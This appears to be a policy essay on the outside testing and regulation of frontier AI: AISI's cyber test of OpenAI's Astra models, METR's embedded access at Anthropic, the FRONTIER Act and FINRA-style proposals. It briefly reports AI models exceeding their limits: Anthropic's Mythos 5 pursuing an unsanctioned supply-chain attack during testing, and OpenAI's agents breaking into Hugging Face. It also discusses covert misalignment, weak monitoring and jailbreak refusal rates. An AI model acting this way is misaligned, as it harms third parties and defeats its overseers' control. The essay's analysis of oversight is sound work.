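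AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published. So after the product was on sale, a government institute supported a company's judgment under the company's own rule.

The test doesn't match the rule exactly. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers both real systems and novel attacks on a "hardened" target. A simulation is better evidence for the second part, but the definition doesn't specify how strong a hardened target's defences must be. AISI presents Zero Energy as a hardened network. Irregular, a private evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to meet the second part under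 AISI's idea of a hardened target, but may not under Irregular's. A public standard would define the word, or at least name someone to settle the disagreement. In this case OpenAI settled it by choosing the stricter reading.

OpenAI also decides which safeguards follow from the rating. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested ways to get round the model's cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so the true risk could be quite different. No official has decided what rate is acceptable, so AISI can measure the safeguards but cannot pass or fail them.

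Companies can also change their own limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models and lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There are good reasons to update a threshold, and public regulators often take far too long to do it. But a company's threshold may change between tests, which is a problem for an outside tester who relies on it. Results are also hard to compare across companies. AISI expects to test other developers' models, and if one of them breaks into Zero Energy as easily as Astra did, its developer may draw a different conclusion under a different framework.

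AISI has begun to fill this gap itself. On October 12, 2026, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and a plan to work on them with industry. If companies adopt these practices and AISI tests whether they follow them, AISI will in practice both set standards and inspect against them, with no law behind either role. It would bring useful experience, some of it painful. During AISI's own testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. In October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Because AISI writes guidance on containing AI agents, someone else should check how well it contains the agents it runs.

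### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check safety commitments and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on October 15. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, working space and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions.

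OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let the testers use their own methods. In mid-November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
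| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | Nearly everything the company's risk team sees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | What the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

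So far, deeper access has led to more redaction. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which drew on a single document, but heavily redacted the November assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently. METR now also works inside OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, so both companies must trust METR's staff to keep their secrets.

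The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for company auditors.

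The most serious complaint is about authority. A bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings, with redactions. Staff numbers matter less, since American banks failed in the financial crisis despite large teams of resident supervisors. Social ties are hard to avoid when so few people can do the work, but job offers are easier to control. The KPMG leak is a good reason to bar METR's embedded staff from joining Anthropic for a year or two.

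### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm in secret. Other claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little damage, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

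Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This endorsement won't last long, because it depends mainly on the models' limited abilities, and each more capable model weakens that argument.

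The METR reviewers came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Readers cannot check that impression against the examples. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not have the access that METR's embedded team has now.

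METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly over AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A nuclear or banking regulator could rule that a firm had crossed a limit, and the firm could appeal. METR can't make such a ruling, so Anthropic's interpretation of its threshold stands unless the company changes its mind.

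### A test for who should audit

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its assessors. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues tried to work out when a company should be allowed to choose its own assessor. They compared nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the EU's audits of large online platforms. They scored the conditions in each industry with rough proxies, such as salaries as a measure of how rare the auditors' skills are.

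Public bodies did more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and where the audits were "critical". An audit is critical, in their sense, when the risks are severe or poorly understood, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation had a lot of public involvement, while private parties did most of the work on radio devices and annual reports. From this, Stein and colleagues derive three steps:

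1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. A company should pick its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits with little sensitive information favours private auditors.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

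They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests of advanced AI that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' governance, most of their security and their results on standard benchmarks. They estimate that public bodies would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat.

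By this logic, AISI was the right kind of body to run the Zero Energy test, but Anthropic should not have been the one to choose METR. There is no standard test for whether a model might secretly work against its developer, and the question is critical, so a public body should appoint the auditor. That body could still appoint METR, which would keep its access and expertise but no longer owe its appointment to Anthropic.

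The evidence for the three steps is limited. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who audits what and do not measure whether any regime works. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Aviation is an awkward model for strong public involvement, because the US regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

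Their study usefully splits an audit into three stages: developing the method and rules, collecting evidence, and judging it. All kinds of auditors can help with the first stage. In nuclear cybersecurity, companies also help collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it. With Astra, AISI developed the test and collected the evidence, and OpenAI made the judgment that had consequences. The study doesn't settle whether one institution should both write rules and inspect.

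### Access or authority

Supporters of AISI's current role argue that companies are open with it because it can't punish them. CEPA says companies trust AISI partly because it hired specialists from leading AI companies. The GPT-5 fixes show that findings can lead to product changes even without legal force. METR's reviews can also have an effect. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version to reflect the changes anticipated in METR's revised review.

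These changes were easy to make, though. OpenAI had strong reasons to close a route to biological weapons before release, and revising a report takes little effort. A finding that required a company to delay or withdraw a profitable model would be a harder case. AISI's result on Astra wasn't such a case, because it agreed with what OpenAI had already announced. Voluntary access is also weakest where it is most needed, since a company that expects a bad result can decline the test.

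Nobody has measured whether having authority over companies makes them less candid. The EU's AI Office was not satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their agents' break-ins. Companies may be less willing to volunteer information about their own accidents, or these two may have been guarded because the AI Office can fine them. The second explanation would support keeping AISI as it is.

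Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Parliament could make AISI's position easier by requiring developers to give it access before they release a powerful model in Britain, while leaving limits, fines and release decisions to another body. Companies would be somewhat less frank once their test results could be used against them, but AISI would no longer depend on their goodwill for access. Requiring companies to respond publicly to its findings within a fixed time would also help, and would be a small burden for any company with a good answer.

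Britain has less leverage than the EU, however. Most leading developers are American, and one that disliked the law could release its models late in Britain or not at all. AISI could then lose the early access developers now give it voluntarily, and might have to test some models as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on.

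## AI proposals in the United States

Like AISI in Britain, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers agree to share and can't order changes to them. Several 2026 proposals would give American AI testing legal force. Under some, a federal official would license private verifiers. Others would create a federally supervised industry body like FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. The proposals differ mainly in who would write the tests and who would run them.

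### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance but doesn't regulate. The department set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. It writes guidance on how to test and secure AI systems, tests leading American models under voluntary agreements, and assesses foreign ones, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

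CAISI therefore does both jobs, but its guidance and test results are not binding. If CAISI could fail a model, companies might be less willing to help NIST write standards. CAISI also has a promotional role, since the Commerce Secretary asked it, when he renamed it, to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

No statute requires CAISI to exist, so a Commerce Secretary could close it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would put CAISI into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Later that month the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to do the same and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by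 House Science* (2026).

Meanwhile the government was improvising its oversight of AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they were a clumsy way to enforce a safety standard, and the companies had no published limit to argue about. The episode helps explain why AI companies began asking for a regulator.

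### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law that also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and Illinois followed in 2026. The California and New York laws let each company write its own limits and don't require anyone outside the company to check them.

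*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws into federal law. The June draft took a similar approach. It would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws, according to a document from Trahan's office reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had already told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

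Replacing state laws could end useful experiments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying a variety of approaches, and Congress could learn from Connecticut's experiment with private verifiers. But companies would find it hard to satisfy fifty different sets of tests, and few states could hire people able to judge the tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill drawn from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer.

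| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
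| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top group contains roughly five companies, and the bill closes a gap in the June draft that would have let a rich company with no sales train powerful models and owe nothing.

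In the yearly audit, an auditor who doesn't need a licence checks whether the company followed its own framework. A licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

To meet the legal definition of "good enough," a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

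Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and gives it a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion, and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the law's strictness would in practice depend on the verifier's judgment.

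#### Getting and losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrective action, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

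The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- The verifier has lost its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified did not reach the required level of safety.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the law.

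A verifier can keep its licence after a model proves unsafe if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This protects honest verifiers, but it also gives every verifier a reason to recommend many remedies, since any of them could later help it keep its licence.

The licence matters more than it would for an ordinary auditor, because the bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence. Without immunity, few organisations could afford to vouch for models that might do billions of dollars in damage. But immunity also removes the threat of ruinous lawsuits that company auditors face, so verifiers would have little to fear if the Under Secretary were weak.

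The Under Secretary would also have a reason to avoid revoking a licence for obsolete or misleading methods, because doing so means conceding that a plan the office approved was, or has become, inadequate. The bill does require the GAO, Congress's auditor, to report annually on whether verifiers are independent and numerous enough. That report is useful, but it covers the market for verifiers rather than the quality of their tests.

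#### From a finding to an order

At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes first. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. A redacted version must be published within 30 days of the company receiving the report. Officials can challenge redactions they think are too broad. The assessment also covers models the company uses only internally.

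The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misrepresenting what it found. It lists no penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, though the Under Secretary might be able to make some of them compulsory by regulation. A company could therefore publish a bad report without making the changes the verifier recommended.

Only an "imminent" catastrophic risk triggers stronger powers. A verifier that finds one must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day order. The company gets a hearing, and a federal court can review the final order. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. This process would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a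 model on these grounds, which would rule out another improvised episode like the one in June.

Two provisions of the bill need revision. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging such risks. This requirement doesn't apply if none have been published, which gives officials a reason not to publish. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

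The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it sets no time limit on this ban. States could still regulate how people use AI, and state attorneys general could receive reports and sue developers. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, praises the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions. Because the ban covers "new" duties, it is unclear whether California could keep enforcing a law it already has.

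### Two other versions of private verification

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is a precursor to the federal scheme. Under its original version, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Applicants would propose their own plans, and an organisation could lose its designation for reasons including a misleading plan, loss of independence or obsolete methods.

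SB 813 made participation voluntary and offered certified developers legal protection if someone sued over an injury. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest companies and gives legal immunity to the verifier instead of the developer. The federal version is better for victims, who could still sue the company that built the model. Under both proposals, though, the company chooses and pays its verifier, as AI companies in the EU normally do with notified bodies, so it can look for one with lenient methods.

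Anthropic prefers a lighter scheme. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

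The best argument for doing without licences is speed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensing rules could take 180 days, and existing companies would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. That is 18 months even if the first licence is issued on the same day as the rules. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about twelvefold by then. But without licences to revoke, the government could only criticise an evaluator that approved everything. A temporary licence for evaluators that already have a track record, such as METR, would save most of the time and keep the power to revoke.

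The difference over emergency orders is just as important. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval is a good protection against a repeat of June, but if a model were helping attackers, even a few days of argument could allow serious harm.

### How FINRA works

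FINRA oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm that sells shares to the public generally has to join and follow FINRA's rules, which have the force of law. FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board adopts it, and the SEC normally has to approve it after public comment. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms' records and premises. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

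FINRA's members fund its work. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 12 of the 22 elected and appointed seats on FINRA's board go to public governors and 10 to industry governors.

The government has more control over FINRA than FINRA's origins suggest. The law of 1934 left stock exchanges to govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers outside the exchanges. As the Cato Institute recounts, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for more of the private bodies' rules and punishments. The SEC also gained the power to change their rules and used informal pressure to influence them.

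A private regulator and the public agency supervising it both failed to stop Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, and FINRA's predecessor received several warnings between 2003 and 2005, but the fraud collapsed only in 2009. Both institutions had inspectors, yet together they did no better than either would have done alone.

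### The Hassabis and Treasury proposals

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Industry would fund it, and a board of independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight. Companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The body would develop these tests with government agencies and national laboratories, and would also run them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

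OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the plan. Agreement among these rivals shows the industry wanted predictability after June, but it is also a reason to look carefully at who would control the board.

A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under the plan, an independent regulator would answer to the SEC, and both Wall Street and the AI companies would help set safety standards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear from Bloomberg's article what tests the plan would require, who would pay, or what the SEC would do.

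The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations for decades, which is the best reason to choose it. But it has no experience judging whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and it lacks the security clearances for some of that work. A supervisor that can't understand the tests can't really question the industry's rules before approving them.

### Three designs

Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate who says he proposed a FINRA for AI in April, adds details that the July plans left out. His industry body would write the rules and carry out inspections, but it would separate the people who design the tests from those who enforce them. All American developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Inspections would cover every stage from the choice of training data to use after release, and would include models that a company keeps for internal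 use.

Thomas would split CAISI to create the supervisor. The staff who test models before release and those who coordinate with other agencies would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The staff who develop standards, deal with foreign governments and assess rival countries' models would stay at NIST. This would keep NIST out of regulation. It would also solve the SEC's problem, because the supervisor could run its own tests and compare the results with the industry body's. Economic models of bribery support having two independent testers. The disadvantage is that the standards staff would no longer work beside the people who see how the tests fail.

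Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He takes the request from electricity regulation, where federal officials can order the body responsible for the grid to propose a standard, and models the power to rewrite rules on the SEC's. The deadline is the best idea in his design, because the SEC already had power over the PCAOB's audit standards and some still went unrevised for two decades.

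He also tries to protect the board from industry and politicians. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and a candidate would need majority support from both groups. Only the board could remove a member. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, so that no single developer paid a large share. Its engineers could earn about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to allow for civil servants.

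Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than another. But if a rule would delay everyone's releases by three months, all the developers have the same reason to oppose it, and a handful of leading companies can coordinate much more easily than thousands of stockbrokers.

Of the three proposals, only the design by Nguyen and colleagues puts rules and inspection in different institutions. The body that defines "safe" and "tested" would take no industry money. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public purpose would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues give as examples RAND, which has long done classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. They compare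 evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose customers were the firms they rated.

Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would cover models still in internal use. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. The body would publish ratings, give the company detailed findings and give the government classified details. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's procedures and monitoring rather than a single test score, because models change quickly.

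The shared tools are the weak point, because industry influence that the proposal keeps out of the rules could return through the design of the tests. The proposal also does not specify what happens if evaluators report that a definition of "safe" is wrong and the body that wrote it disagrees. Requiring that body to respond within a fixed time would be an easy addition.

The Cato Institute objects to putting so much power in one private body and would create several. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Each private body would develop its own tests, and each federal agency would compare its evaluators and step in when one repeatedly missed serious dangers. CAISI would keep them all informed, decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard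 for every body's tests. Either only federal agencies could stop a release, impose a fine or compel disclosure, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt agency review.

Specialised agencies would be better able to question their evaluators than the SEC would. Competing bodies could also expose weaknesses in each other's tests, though companies might try to fall under the most lenient one. The harder problem is that the same model can write malicious software and advise on pathogens, so its developer could face several regulators, each seeing only part of the risk. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its own developer. Political support for the agencies also varies. Roll Call reports that objections to the cybersecurity agency helped delay renewal of an unrelated law on sharing threat information.

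| Design | Who sets the standards | Who inspects | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, and verifiers propose methods | Licensed verifiers that the developers hire | Commerce Secretary |
| Thomas | Industry body, with the supervisor's approval | Industry body, with the supervisor able to test too | Mainly the supervisor |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A body with no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Not specified |
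| Cato Institute | Several private bodies, above a minimum set by CAISI | Evaluators in each field | Federal agencies |

### Constitutional objections

American courts let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency remains in charge. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. An AI industry body would risk a similar ruling if its supervisor could only accept or reject its rules, so Thomas wants the supervisor to be able to write them.

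Punishment is harder to delegate to a private body than rule-writing. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm, which would have put it out of business, before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking the release of an AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably expect at least as much review. Speed is one of the main arguments for a private body, but the body would be least able to act quickly when a dangerous model had to be stopped at once. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty because its verifiers only report, and a federal official gives the order to stop a model.

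The Cato Institute thinks private regulators face a tension that pushes them towards government control, whatever Congress intends. A loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while close supervision requires approvals and appeals that bring back the delays Congress wanted to escape. Securities regulation has moved towards government control for ninety years, but FINRA still employs its own examiners and writes rules, so closer supervision has not made it pointless.

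Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an industry body's private board is now the better protection against political interference. That protection is untested, and the Supreme Court weakened similar protection at the PCAOB in 2010. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, and that difference might be enough for the protection to hold up. But a court could still decide that people who exercise government power must answer to the president.

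### Amodei's outline and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on Congress to require the largest developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

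Unlike most proposals, the waiting period would give inspectors time to examine a model before the company depends on it. But someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger". On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The two companies most willing to be limited disagreed about the measure, which is a good reason to let someone else choose it.

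David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act reduces that danger by requiring verifiers only for the biggest spenders, and a waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than a start-up that is far behind. Capture is a more serious worry if the companies also choose their inspectors and write the tests.

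### Where the bills stand

None of this had become federal law by early December 2026. Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). By September 17, House committees had approved 11, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so the bill to put CAISI into law was still waiting for one. On September 16, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer had led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

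The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and hoped to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

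Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where committees can change them before voting on them.
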